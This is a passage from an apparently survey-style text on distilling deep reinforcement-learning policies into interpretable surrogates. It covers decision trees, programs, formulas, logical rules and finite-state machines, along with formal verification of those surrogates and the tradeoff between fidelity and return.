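The copy that always goes left makes a single mistake, walking past the prize at −8, but that mistake loses it the entire reward. The copy that always goes right disagrees with the teacher at every position except the last. Only the step from 8 to 9 loses any reward, and the loss is 0.5, because before then the teacher could still turn round and collect the 30. DAgger's error count would rank the first copy higher, even though the second is better by the exact loss.

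However, the weight in VIPER's fourth step would not help here. At every position from −8 to 8, some action leaves the agent with no chance of reward, so these positions all get the same weight, 30, and the copy that always goes left would still be rated better. The example gives good reason to measure mistakes by how much reward they lose, but VIPER's particular weight has to be justified by experiments.

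### How large the trees were

In the main experiment, which produced the 769-node Pong tree, VIPER ran for 80 rounds of ten games. The table shows the smallest tree that reached each score:

| Pong score | VIPER | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 nodes | 127 nodes |
| 20 | 127 nodes | 3,459 nodes |
| 21 (perfect) | 769 nodes | 7,967 nodes |

VIPER's tree needed six times as many nodes to raise its score from 20 to the maximum of 21, so a reader who can accept an occasional lost point can use a much simpler tree.

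The size of the tree depends heavily on the task. In one version of cart-pole, the pole-balancing task, a tree with just three nodes (one test and two actions) earned the maximum reward. Half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner whose actions are continuous forces, needed 9,757 nodes, too many for anyone to read as a whole. That tree scored 4,014, about 96% of the network's 4,189.

VIPER's size advantage over DAgger may not hold in general. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) compared the two ways of collecting data on the original Atari Pong and found that trees of the same size performed about equally well. They suggest three possible reasons: their teacher had no well-estimated Q-function, their trees could use more complex tests, and they limited the number of leaves rather than the depth. The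 comparison shows at least that the choice of tests can matter more than the weighting of states.

Researchers can also shrink a tree after fitting it. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) removes parts of a distilled tree one at a time and records the reward after each removal, so that a user can see how much each simplification lowers the reward. *SPOT* (2025) optimises the tree directly for return, without a teacher.

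If a user only needs to know what the agent will do next, a different kind of tree may be enough. Mern, Krishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies*, simulate the teacher many times from the current state and group the runs by the actions it takes. Each node is a future action with an estimated probability, and a limit on the number of branches keeps the tree small. An official reviewing a plan to distribute vaccines between cities could see the likely course of action before approving the first step. The tree doesn't test features, so it doesn't explain why the agent prefers one action to another.

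### What a tree makes checkable

Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because computers can check them. A tree divides all possible states into boxes and assigns one action to each box. This reduces a question about infinitely many states to one about a few hundred boxes.

The simplest property to check is robustness, which is how far the features can change before the action does. Suppose a tree chooses "up" when the ball is approaching at a speed above 0 and is more than 4 pixels above the paddle. If the ball's speed is 3 and its height is 12, reaching a box with another action would require the speed to change by 3 or the height by 8, so the action stays the same as long as every feature is off by less than 3. For the 769-node Pong tree, this calculation took under three seconds per state. For a network trained on the same features, the verification tool Reluplex took between 12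 and 649 seconds on four states and did not finish the fifth within an hour.

A robust policy can still choose bad actions. Proving that a policy never loses also requires the rules of the game. Bastani and colleagues didn't have these for Atari Pong, so they wrote a toy version. A wall replaces the opponent, the paddle moves along the bottom of the screen, and the game ends when the ball gets past it. They trained a network on the toy game and extracted a tree with 31 nodes. The network and the tree both lasted the maximum 250 steps in all 50 test games.

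The proof shows that every ball that starts in the upper half of the screen returns there within 40 steps. If this is true, the ball will keep returning and the agent never loses. The ball moves in straight lines between bounces, and the tree's action is constant within each box, so the researchers could write this claim as linear inequalities. They gave its negation to Z3, a program that searches for values that satisfy such formulas. If no such values exist, the claim is proved.

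Z3 found a losing state. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. This failure had not appeared in the 50 test games. The researchers examined it and found a region of states in which the tree's action was clearly poor. They repaired the tree by adding one test at the top that chooses a safer action in that region. Lengthening the paddle by one unit also worked. After either change, Z3 proved that the tree never loses, and each check took less than five seconds.

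The original network did not lose from that state, so turning the network into a tree introduced this fault. Bastani and colleagues add that they could not tell whether the network loses from some other state. A proof about the tree is a good reason to use the tree to play, but it doesn't by itself prove anything about the network.

In cart-pole, whether such a proof succeeds depends on the property being proved. For a tree that moves the cart to the right, the researchers used Z3 to prove that the pole stays up, but only for the first ten steps and with a simplified model of the physics. In another version, they wanted to prove that the system settles into its upright position. The reward only required the pole not to fall, so the network and its tree both earned the maximum reward without having this property. The researchers had to extract a new tree from a conventional controller designed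 for stability. They could then prove that the system settles under the new tree's control if it starts close enough to upright.

### Tests that compare two features

A tree that tests one number at a time can't easily compare two objects unless it is given the distance between them, as the SCoBots showed. INTERPRETER, the method Kohler and colleagues propose, automatically adds the difference between every pair of features, so the tree can check "ball height minus paddle height is greater than 4" in a single test.

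The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of features. Seaquest has 172 features and therefore 14,706 pairs, which were too many to fit in the computer's memory. Many of these features never change, and removing them left 54 features and 1,431 pairs. INTERPRETER then collects data with DAgger or with VIPER's weighting, fits a tree with a limited number of leaves, and converts it into a Python program of if-else statements.

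With 64 nodes, these programs did at least as well as their teachers in six of eight Atari games. Even large trees with single-feature tests scored far below the teachers. In simulated robot tasks, the programs matched their teachers on the half-cheetah and the swimmer but could not control a walking robot or a hopping robot.

Users can edit the programs directly. The Pong program used the opponent's vertical position in one of its six tests. When Kohler and colleagues replaced it with the ball's vertical position, the program played as well as before and no longer got worse when the opponent stopped moving after its shots. Delfosse and colleagues had to train a new agent to fix the same problem. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the agent earned points for shooting enemies and rarely brought rescued divers to the surface. Adding one line that sends the submarine up when a diver is on board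 raised the share of games with at least one diver saved from 18.6% to 98.5%.

Adding every difference can also produce tests that mean little. In a farming simulation, the researchers distilled a human expert's rule, which applies fixed amounts of fertiliser 39, 45 and 80 days after planting. The program always chose the same action as the expert's rule, but its tests subtract the number of days, or the weight of the plants, from a figure for nitrogen. A reader would struggle to recover the expert's simple schedule from these tests.

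### Trees for teams

Further problems arise when several agents have to work together. Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *MAVIPER*, first tried IVIPER, a straightforward extension that runs VIPER for one agent at a time while all the others keep their networks. Each tree therefore learns to work with expert teammates, but when the whole team switches to small trees, it has to work with other small trees instead.

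One test task has two defenders, two targets and an intruder. Only the defenders know which target is real, and they succeed if they cover both. IVIPER's trees for both defenders mostly used the position of the real target. This leaves the other target open and shows the intruder which one is real.

MAVIPER fits the trees together. All the trees play in the same games when it collects data. It grows them in turn, one level at a time, and uses provisional full-size trees to predict what each agent will eventually do. If too few of the agents would act correctly in a state, it drops that state from the data, because one agent's correct action is of little use there. It also changes the weight for agent $i$ to an average over the other agents' possible actions $a_{-i}$:

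$$\tilde\ell_i(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a_{-i}}\Big[Q_i^*(s, \pi_i^*(s), a_{-i}) - \min_{a_i} Q_i^*(s, a_i, a_{-i})\Big].$$

With MAVIPER, each defender's tree mostly used the position of a different target. These defenders succeeded 77% of the time against a range of intruders, compared with 33% for IVIPER's. The trees had a depth of only four. When a single agent switched to a tree of depth six, the team kept at least 75% of its original performance in every environment. However, replacing a whole team's networks was harder, and in some settings MAVIPER had no clear advantage over IVIPER.

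### Checking a team of drones

In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) turn the policies of a team of simulated drones into decision trees for formal verification. The drones search a 20-by-20 grid for three targets and exchange messages from a vocabulary of 128 symbols. For each of five drones, the researchers fitted a tree to 100,000 recorded decisions.

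Trees matched the networks' actions 78.2% of the time when they received the drones' raw observations, and 97.9% of the time with 50 designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target and the number of identical messages. But each tree had about 1,800 internal nodes, so they are for computers to check rather than for people to read. For human inspection, the researchers suggest extracting the 8 to 15 nodes that lead to a dangerous situation.

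They translated the trees into the language of PRISM, a program that calculates how likely a system is to reach a given kind of state. A model of all five drones would be too large, so they checked pairs. The probability that any two drones collide is at most the sum over all pairs:

$$P(\text{any collision}) \le \sum_{i<j} P(i \text{ and } j \text{ collide}).$$

The result was 0.3%, below the limit of 1%. The trees met 16 of 18 requirements, including all five for safety. The two they missed were finding all the targets in time often enough and dividing the work clearly enough.

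These results are much weaker than the proof for toy Pong. When PRISM checks one pair, it represents the other drones by statistics from 1,000 simulated runs, and those statistics may be wrong. Farooq and Iqbal estimate an error of up to 0.08 percentage points per pair. For seven drones, they add this up over 21 pairs to get 1.68 points, yet conclude that the total stays well below 1%, which can't be right. Even with five drones, errors of that size in all ten pairs would raise the 0.3% to 1.1%. The true figure may well be low, since the original networks collided in only 0.2% of simulated games, but those tests don't prove it.

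### Regions instead of branches

Trees are poorly suited to controlling robots because each leaf normally gives one fixed action, whereas a motor may need a force that changes smoothly. This is why the tree for half-cheetah needed thousands of nodes. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) replaces the tree with a set of reference points. Each state belongs to its nearest point, which divides the states into regions called Voronoi cells, and each region has its own linear formula for the action.

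The method starts with one region and fits its formula to 100 recorded games. It then uses the teacher's Q-function to find states that are some distance from the reference point and in which the formula's action has a low value. It places new reference points among these states, refits all the formulas and repeats the process.

One result for Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, has only three regions. In the middle one, the force is

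$$F = -1.846x + 39.945v - 1.567,$$

where $x$ is the position and $v$ the velocity. At $x = -0.573$, a car at rest gets a force of −0.51, which pushes it backwards up the opposite slope. If it passes the same place at a velocity of 0.03, the force is 0.69 and speeds it up towards the goal. So a single formula covers both halves of the manoeuvre.

The table compares this method with a version that places new points at random. All the figures are averages over 20 runs.

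| Task | Teacher's return | Return, Q-function | Regions | Return, random | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple navigation | 15.2 | 13.5 | 3.6 | 13.4 | 6.4 |
| Mountain Car | 93.7 | 90.8 | 5.8 | 91.9 | 14.4 |
| Lunar Lander | 161.8 | 154.8 | 55.9 | 160.8 | 152.0 |
| Bipedal Walker | 313.0 | 226.0 | 116.7 | 195.1 | 363.8 |

Using the Q-function mainly reduces the number of regions needed. It noticeably improved the return only for the walking robot, where the versions with and without it both fell far short of the teacher. One weakness is that the method looks for states with a low value rather than states where the formula does worse than the teacher. For example, it would add regions for a lander that cannot avoid crashing, even if the formula copied the teacher exactly. VIPER avoids this by using the difference between two values.

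The formulas are easy to read, but the borders between regions are not. In Bipedal Walker, a state has 24 features, and a reader can only find out which formula applies by computing the distance to every reference point. Deproost and colleagues acknowledge this and leave a better description of the borders to future work.

### A tree that outlasted its teacher

In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026), a decision tree had to keep a simulated power grid running. The grid has 14 substations and 20 lines. A line that stays overloaded may disconnect and cause others to fail. To relieve a line, the agent can choose from 219 actions, each of which changes how equipment is connected within a substation.

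The researchers recorded the teacher's play instead of using DAgger, and kept only states in which at least one line was above 85% of its capacity, since quiet periods need no decisions. This filter serves the same purpose as VIPER's weight, but it uses a fixed rule from the domain instead of a Q-function. The tree has 100 leaves, 199 nodes and a depth of 18.

The decision tree chose the network's preferred action in only 78.3% of test states, but it kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 test episodes, compared with 37 for the network and 3 for an agent that did nothing. A random forest of 100 larger trees agreed with the network in 63.3% of states and also lasted the full three weeks in 59 episodes.

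Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the network had not finished learning and sometimes picked a poor action at random, while the tree always makes the same choice in the same state. If so, the network might match the tree by always taking its most probable action. The task may also not need all 219 actions. The network mostly chose two of them, and a single leaf of the tree, which always chooses one of those two, covers 89.6% of the recorded states.

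The researchers also shuffled the values of one feature at a time and found that the network depends mostly on how heavily the lines are loaded, while the tree depends mostly on how the equipment is currently connected. Operators may find the tree's rules easy to follow, but the rules could fail when the same connections occur with different loads. The tree briefly pushed a line more than 20% over its limit in one episode that it completed. The researchers didn't formally verify the tree, and they recommend independent safety checks before it controls a real grid.

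## Can programs, formulas, rules or automata replace the tree?

An ordinary decision tree tests one feature at a time, gives a fixed action at each leaf, and uses only the current state, given as a fixed-length list of features. Other symbolic surrogates avoid some of these limits. A program can do arithmetic on past readings, a formula can vary its output smoothly, a logical rule can apply to any number of objects, and an automaton has memory. These surrogates are often harder to fit than trees, because the number of possible programs or formulas grows very quickly with their length.

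### Programs that imitate a network

In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) fitted programs to networks that drive a car in the racing simulator TORCS. Each program receives recent readings from 29 sensors and sets the steering or the acceleration.

A person first writes a sketch, a grammar that limits what the programs can look like. In this sketch, if-else conditions choose between PID controllers, a standard tool in engineering. A PID controller has a target for a sensor reading and adds three terms: the current gap to the target, the sum of recent gaps, and the latest change in the reading. The search has to find the conditions, the sensors and the numbers.

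One of the programs it found sets the acceleration from the engine speed $r$, on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$3.97\,(g - r_t) + 0.01 \sum_{k=0}^{4} (g - r_{t-k}) + 48.79\,(r_{t-1} - r_t).$$

The target $g$ is 0.44 if the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track, and 0.40 otherwise. Suppose the car is in the middle and the engine speed has been steady at 0.42. The result is about 0.08, so the car accelerates gently. If the engine speed has just risen from 0.41 to 0.42, the last term contributes −0.49 and the result is about −0.41. The program therefore reduces acceleration while the engine speed is rising, even when that speed is still below the target. A tree with a fixed action at each leaf can't do this.

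The search works as follows:

1. The teacher drives a lap, and the algorithm records the sensor readings and the teacher's actions.
2. The algorithm generates several programs that act like the teacher, lets each one drive, and starts from the one with the highest reward.
3. The current program drives a lap, and the algorithm adds the new readings to the data with the teacher's actions, as in DAgger.
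4. It lists programs with a similar structure, shorter ones first, tunes their numbers, and keeps the program $e$ that is closest to the teacher $e_N$ over all recorded histories $h$:
$$d(e_N, e) = \sum_{h} \lVert e(h) - e_N(h) \rVert.$$
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the reward stops improving.

In the twelve hours allowed, the search without step 3 found no program that could finish a lap. The table shows lap times in minutes and seconds.

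| Driver | CG-Speedway-1 | Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Network (teacher) | 0:54.27 | 1:49.66 |
| Program | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |
| Program without if-else | 1:01.60 | 2:45.13 |
| Program found without a teacher | 2:07.09 | no lap finished |

The program was 13% slower than the network on the easier track and 45% slower on the harder one. The if-else conditions made almost no difference on the easier track, so a reader could ignore them there.

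Verma and colleagues then tested the network and the programs on four new tracks. The network crashed on all four, after 1.6 to 3.2 kilometres, while the programs finished every lap. The programs also steered more smoothly and coped better with faulty sensors. When the researchers blocked the sensors for engine speed and track position half the time, the program drove 1,976 metres on CG-Speedway-1 and the network drove 21 metres.

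A program that behaves so differently from the network can't explain why the network crashes. The acceleration program uses only two of the 29 sensors, but the network may use the others.

### Programs proposed by language models

In more recent work, a language model proposes the changes to the program. The model usually writes variants, an automatic test scores them, and the search continues from the better ones. *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (2025) and *Code Evolution for Control* (2026) use this kind of search to find control policies written as code.

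Such a program is a surrogate only if the search scores it by its closeness to a neural policy rather than by its return.

*Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax* (2026) describes a program that turns a goal written in a special language into a controller for the survival game Craftax. A language model edits the code only during development, so the finished program runs without it and people can inspect the controllers. The researchers supply the goal language and the skills, and the search over code edits improves how the controller uses those skills.

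*Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) leaves the agent unchanged and evolves a program that replaces the record of past events with a short, regularly updated state. The search favours programs that give the agent a higher return and produce simpler states. This is closer to semantic augmentation than to a surrogate, because the agent still makes the decision.

Researchers could also search for the program closest to a neural teacher by having a language model propose programs and scoring each one with the distance that Verma and colleagues use.

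### Formulas

Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits a table of numbers. *S-REINFORCE* (Dutta, Wang and colleagues, 2023) does this with genetic programming. It starts with 2,000 random formulas, selects those that fit best, combines parts of them, makes random changes and repeats. The formulas have to reproduce the action probabilities of a network that is still learning, so it refits them every ten episodes. In some episodes the formula chooses the actions, and the network learns from the result.

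For cart-pole, the probability of pushing the cart to the right was

$$0.48 + 2\theta + 0.595\,\omega,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle of the pole and $\omega$ is how fast the angle changes. With $\theta = 0.1$ and $\omega = 0.2$, the probability is 0.80. Both directions are equally likely when $2\theta + 0.595\,\omega = 0.02$. On a graph of angle against speed, this is a slanted line, which an ordinary tree can only approximate with a staircase of many tests. It is also obvious from the formula that the cart's own position and speed play no part.

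The average reward was 198 with this method and 189 with ordinary training. The network chooses most of the actions in the combined method, so the scores don't measure how well the formula would play alone.

A formula can also reveal odd behaviour, or what looks like it. In Lunar Lander, the formula for the average setting of the side engines was

$$0.95\,\frac{\theta\,\omega\,c}{y},$$

where $\theta$ is the craft's tilt, $\omega$ its rotation speed, $y$ its height, and $c$ is 1 if a certain leg touches the ground and 0 if it doesn't. In the air, $c$ is 0, so the average setting is exactly zero, and the side engines fire only at settings beyond 0.5 in either direction. The agent was still landing badly, with an average reward of −275. It may have hardly used its side engines in the air, or the formula may just fit the network badly. Dutta and colleagues themselves blame poorly fitted formulas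 for a drop in reward during training on this task.

Their last task was to build molecules one symbol at a time. The state was a list of 1,024 yes-or-no features of the molecule, and there were 45 possible actions, each with its own formula. One of them simplifies to

$$\log \pi(a_1) = s_{697} - 2\cos(s_{408}) - \cos(s_{621}) - s_{936} - s_{131}.$$

The formula is short, but each $s$ is either 0 or 1, so taking its cosine is a needlessly complicated way to choose between two numbers. A chemist would also have to find out what feature 408 represents in the molecule.

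### Learning objects and equations together

The formulas above need named inputs. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations*, present INSIGHT, a method that starts from Atari images:

1. Existing image models outline and track the objects in about 10,000 frames of each game.
2. A small network learns from these outlines to predict each object's coordinates.
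3. A neural policy plays the game and learns from reward. It uses the small network's hidden activity, which is richer than the coordinates.
4. At the same time, a set of equations learns to reproduce the neural policy's action probabilities from the coordinates alone.

The equations come from a network whose units compute squares, cubes, products and sums. A penalty pushes most of the network's weights towards zero, leaving equations short enough to write down. The table shows scores for five of the nine games, averaged over three runs.

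| Game | Equations | Neural agent | Neural agent using only coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.9 | 20.4 | 19.8 |
| Beam Rider | 3,828 | 3,868 | 1,614 |
| Breakout | 410 | 260 | 357 |
| Q*bert | 16,979 | 17,879 | 13,269 |
| Seaquest | 2,666 | 1,805 | 1,411 |

The equations did about as well as the neural agent or better. They also outperformed the agent in the last column, although both choose actions from coordinates. Luo and colleagues suggest that coordinates are too limited for exploring a game. In INSIGHT, the neural policy explores, and the equations only have to reproduce what it has learned.

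The coordinates may not mean quite what their names suggest. Training also adjusts the small network to make the equations match the neural policy better, which could let other information into the coordinates, as in a leaky concept bottleneck. In five games, this joint training made the coordinates of the objects in the equations more accurate. But in Freeway they were still off by 15% of the screen on average, so a variable named after a car only roughly gives the car's position.

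Luo and colleagues also had GPT-4 explain the equations in plain language. At first it replied only that the policy was complex, so they told it to work through the equations step by step. Its explanation for one frame of Pong was that the choice depended more on the opponent's paddle than on the ball. Other researchers found the same shortcut by reading a SCoBot's tree. However, GPT-4's explanation was wrong about the movement of the agent's own paddle, and Luo and colleagues did not measure how often such mistakes occur. INSIGHT's equations also can't express logical operations such as "and" or "or", which trees and rules can express easily.

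### Lists of rules

*Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning* (Coppens, Steckelmacher et al., 2021) turns a policy into an ordered list of if-then rules, in which the first rule that applies determines the action. Such a list can express about as much as a tree but is often shorter. The method shortens the list further by accepting several actions as correct in the same state, namely all those at least 90% as probable as the network's most probable action.

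In one example, an agent has to reach the top right corner of a 20 by 20 grid. In most cells, going up and going right are equally good. If the training data list only one of the two, picked at random, the rule "go right unless you are in the last column" looks wrong in almost half of the cells it covers. When both count as correct, two rules are enough: go right until the last column, then go up. These rules lead the agent through a patch of mud in the middle, which lowers its reward, so a refinement step adds exceptions for the cells around the mud.

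Coppens and colleagues then tried the method on a Mario game. The first attempt produced ten rules, seven of which made Mario jump. He couldn't finish the level with these rules because he also has to move right. The researchers let the network play again, collected the states in which the rules didn't match its actions, and used them to split the faulty rules. The refined list scored about as well as the network over 50 games, but it is harder to read than the first ten rules. One of the new rules has seven conditions, such as "no red coin at position (1, 2)".

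### Rules about any number of objects

A tree for driving through a junction needs separate features for each of the other cars. A logical rule can instead use a variable that stands for any car, as in this invented example: "slow down if any car is crossing and is less than 20 metres away". Inductive logic programming learns such rules from examples.

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) record an agent's actions and translate each state into facts, using predicates that a person has defined. A set of rules fits an example if it derives the agent's action, and no other, from these facts. A program called ILASP searches for the shortest set of rules that fits the examples.

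In one experiment, two robots deliver shelves in a warehouse. The rules for one of them include:

- Go forward if you are carrying nothing and a requested shelf is at most one cell to the north.
- Turn right if you are carrying a requested shelf and the delivery point is at least one cell to the east.

The rules work only if the robot is facing north or if "north" means straight ahead, because the vocabulary has no predicate for which way the robot is facing.

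Veronese and colleagues propose four measures for such rules:

| Measure | What it computes |
|---|---|
| Activation rate | How often the rules derive an action when the agent takes it |
| Feature coverage | The share of all conditions in the rules that use a certain predicate |
| Syntactic distance | How few rules two rule sets have in common |
| Semantic distance | How much the actions that two rule sets derive in the same states differ |

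Only the activation rate compares the rules with the agent. For an action $a$, it is

$$\alpha(a) = \frac{\text{times the agent took } a \text{ and the rules derive } a}{\text{times the agent took } a}.$$

If the robot goes forward 200 times and the rules derive "forward" in 60 of those cases, the rate is 0.3. This rate measures recall but not precision. It doesn't count cases in which the rules derive "forward" and the robot does something else, so the useless rule "always go forward" would score a perfect 1.

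Even by this lenient measure, the warehouse rules did poorly. Their activation rate rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30% at the end, so they don't account for most of what the robots do. The rate was much higher for loading a shelf than for moving, perhaps because a robot can reach the same place in many ways. The loading rules also held up best in larger warehouses.

The two distances are useful for comparing agents. During training, the robots' rules became more similar in the actions they derive but not in their wording. In another game, where two agents defend a target against an intruder, the defenders' rules differed from each other almost as much as from the intruder's, probably because each defender learned to cover a different place.

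### Automata for agents with memory

Some agents use a recurrent network, which carries a list of numbers from one step to the next. An ordinary tree can't represent this memory, but a Moore machine can. It has a finite number of internal states, each with an action, and a table that gives the next state for each combination of current state and observation.

Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, convert a recurrent network into such a machine:

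1. They run the agent and record its memory and its processed observations.
2. They train two autoencoders, one for each, to rebuild these numbers from a short code in which every entry is −1, 0 or 1.
3. They insert the autoencoders into the network, so that everything passes through the codes. If the agent then plays worse, they train it to match the original network's action probabilities.
4. They run the altered network and treat each code that occurs as a state or an observation of the machine.
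5. A standard algorithm merges states that are equivalent.

This machine describes the altered network itself, whereas most surrogates are separate copies of their teacher. The method found the simplest correct machine in 11 of 12 attempts on artificial tasks where the researchers already knew the answer. The table shows one of the best-scoring machines for each of five Atari games.

| Game | Network's score | Machine's score | States before merging | States after | Observations after |
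|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373 | 3 | 10 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26 | 24 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 100 | 1,173 | 13 | 79 |
| Breakout | 773 | 423 | 1,898 | 8 | 30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,430 | 1,931 | 6 | 27 |

In Pong, the next state depends only on the observation, so the machine doesn't use its memory. In Bowling, there is only one observation, so the machine ignores the screen and plays a fixed sequence of moves. According to Koul and colleagues, this is hard to notice by watching the agent. The loss in Breakout comes from a rare situation. After clearing the first wall, the player has to press a button to continue, and the machine never does.

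### Decisions that make no difference

A very small machine can still be hard to understand. In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) found that merging equivalent states groups frames that have nothing obvious in common to a person. They therefore keep the full machine and simplify only its diagram, for example by drawing a long sequence without choices as a single arrow. This leaves the decision points, where the next state depends on what the agent observes.

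They then test whether each decision matters by removing one branch at a time, sending the agent down the most common branch instead, and letting it play. If the score drops by no more than a set amount, they leave the branch out.

One Pong machine had a decision point that it reached once per round. The researchers found that its choice there depended on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds. After they removed the decision point, the agent played the same moves whatever was on the screen and still scored 21. The same happened in all seven Atari games they studied. In Space Invaders, they could remove all 102 decision points of one machine without losing any points.

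This was possible because the games had no randomness, so a fixed sequence of moves always led to the same result. In Lunar Lander, which involves chance, one machine still had 184 of its 195 decision points. In Atari games with randomness, the machines had too many states for the researchers to analyse easily.

The test shows only which of the network's decisions affect the score. The original Pong network did react to the ball, so a saliency map that highlighted the ball would have been correct, but people would probably have wrongly concluded that the agent was following the ball in order to hit it. The simplified machine, however, leaves out this reaction, so it no longer describes the network.

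### How much a person has to supply

Inductive logic programming depends most on people, because they define every predicate. Veronese and colleagues tested their vocabulary by randomly changing details in the rules, such as which kind of shelf the robot is carrying. Changing the details about the other robot made the least difference, so they could probably drop the predicate that describes it. But this test can't detect a missing predicate.

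People supplied much of the solution for the racing programs in advance, through a sketch based on PID controllers. When Verma and colleagues removed the sketch but kept the programming language, the search found no program that could finish a lap. Some of the driving skill therefore came from engineers' knowledge of these controllers rather than from the network.

Formulas need a list of allowed functions, which Dutta and colleagues chose by trial and error. INSIGHT also needs such a list, but it gets its objects from existing image models. To understand the equations, someone still has to work out which object each coordinate belongs to.

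Automaton extraction needs no vocabulary, so its states and observations have no names. To understand the Boxing machine, a reader would have to look at frames for each of its 79 observations and guess what they have in common, as with the unnamed clusters in Go. A machine is easier to understand when its inputs already have names. For cart-pole, Danesh and colleagues obtained a machine with one decision point for pushing left and one for pushing right. It switches from left to right when the pole's velocity becomes positive, and it scored the same as the full machine.

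## What should a symbolic surrogate match, and how closely does it match it?

The designers of any surrogate have to decide whether it should repeat the teacher's mistakes. It should if it is meant to explain the teacher, because its users need to know what the network will get wrong, but not if it will replace the teacher.

Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, described this conflict for classifiers and called it the fidelity–accuracy dilemma. Accuracy is how often the rules extracted from a network give the correct answer, and fidelity is how often they give the same answer as the network.

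Suppose a network is right in 90 of 100 cases. Rules that copy it exactly have 100% fidelity and 90% accuracy, while rules that are always right have 100% accuracy and 90% fidelity. In each of the ten cases the network gets wrong, the rules can't match both the network and the correct answer, so their fidelity and accuracy can't add up to more than 190%.

Zhou proposes dropping one of the two measures. Researchers who use a network to obtain good rules should ignore fidelity, and those who want to understand the network should ignore accuracy. For the second group, rules that outperform the network are undesirable because they hide its errors. For example, the decision tree that lasted longer on the power grid than the network it was trained to imitate is a good replacement but a poor guide to when the network will fail.

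### From correct answers to returns

Bewley applies the dilemma to agents, where it is harder because there is no list of correct actions. The nearest equivalent of accuracy is the return the surrogate earns when it plays. Designers might instead want the surrogate's return to be close to the teacher's, but two policies can earn the same return in very different ways.

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), the teacher policy balances a pole with smoothly varying forces and always earns the maximum return of 1,000. A decision tree fitted to it also balanced the pole for the full 1,000 steps in all 50 test episodes, and on recorded states its forces closely tracked the teacher's. But when the tree was in control, it switched rapidly between extreme forces. An engineer who compared only the returns would miss this switching, which could wear out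 a real motor.

Bewley sees no sensible compromise between using a surrogate to replace the network and using it to explain the network. A replacement should be judged by its return, but a surrogate meant to explain the network is a "scientific instrument" and should not be judged by how well it plays.

That is slightly too strict. Letting a surrogate play is a useful check, because if a surrogate of a strong player keeps losing, it must have left out something the player does. But a good score doesn't show that the surrogate plays the way the original player does.

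### Which states to count

A surrogate's fidelity depends on which states researchers use to measure it. Bewley distinguishes the teacher's states, the surrogate's states and states chosen for their importance. The same surrogate can have very different fidelity on each.

A hypothetical Pong surrogate disagrees with its teacher in 10 of 1,000 frames from the teacher's games. All ten are among the 50 frames in which the ball is about to reach the paddle. When the surrogate plays, its mistakes leave the paddle out of position in 30% of frames. It picks the action the teacher would choose in half of those frames and in 99% of the rest.

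| States | Fidelity | When this is the right measure |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's games | 990/1,000 = 99% | The teacher stays in use, and people want to know what it normally does |
| Surrogate's games | 0.7 × 99% + 0.3 × 50% ≈ 84% | The surrogate will play, and its designers want to find where it departs from the teacher |
| Frames with the ball about to arrive | 40/50 = 80% | People have a question about these frames, such as why the teacher loses points |

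Bewley considers the teacher's states the obvious default for an explanation. But most frames in a game may be unimportant, so high average fidelity can hide errors in the few that decide the outcome. Measuring fidelity over critical states avoids this problem. Researchers should fix the rule for choosing those states in advance, because otherwise they could pick states that make the surrogate look good. For example, the rule could select all states in which the teacher's best and worst actions differ in value by more than a set amount.

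If the surrogate itself will play, its return already measures how well it does the job, so its fidelity on the states it visits is only a diagnostic. VIPER and DAgger collect such states during training because the surrogate will have to act in them.

Bewley also mentions the stricter target of matching how often the teacher visits each state and takes each action there. Only one policy produces any given set of these frequencies, so a tree that matched them perfectly would reproduce the teacher's policy. But a small tree usually can't match them perfectly, and a closer match doesn't necessarily improve either fidelity or return.

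### What 99% agreement means over a whole game

If a surrogate agrees with its teacher with probability $q$ at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance that it agrees for $T$ steps in a row is $q^T$. With 99% agreement and 200 steps, this is

$$0.99^{200} \approx 0.13.$$

So the surrogate would match the teacher at every step in only about one game in eight. To have an even chance of matching it for a whole game, the surrogate would need 99.65% agreement per step. For a 90% chance, it would need 99.95%.

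The value of $q$ should be measured on the states the teacher visits. Until their first disagreement, the two policies choose the same actions and so visit the same states, provided chance events in the game also turn out the same. After that, they may be in different states, so fidelity measured on the teacher's games no longer indicates how often they will agree.

In practice, disagreements are rarely independent. In 100 games of 200 steps, 99% agreement means 200 disagreements. If they all occur in ten games with an unusual opponent, the surrogate matches the teacher completely in the other 90. Many disagreements are also harmless, such as moving the paddle up a moment early when the ball is far away. The 13% is therefore a reason not to treat 99% agreement as almost perfect, but it doesn't mean the surrogate will lose.

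### Where fidelity and performance part

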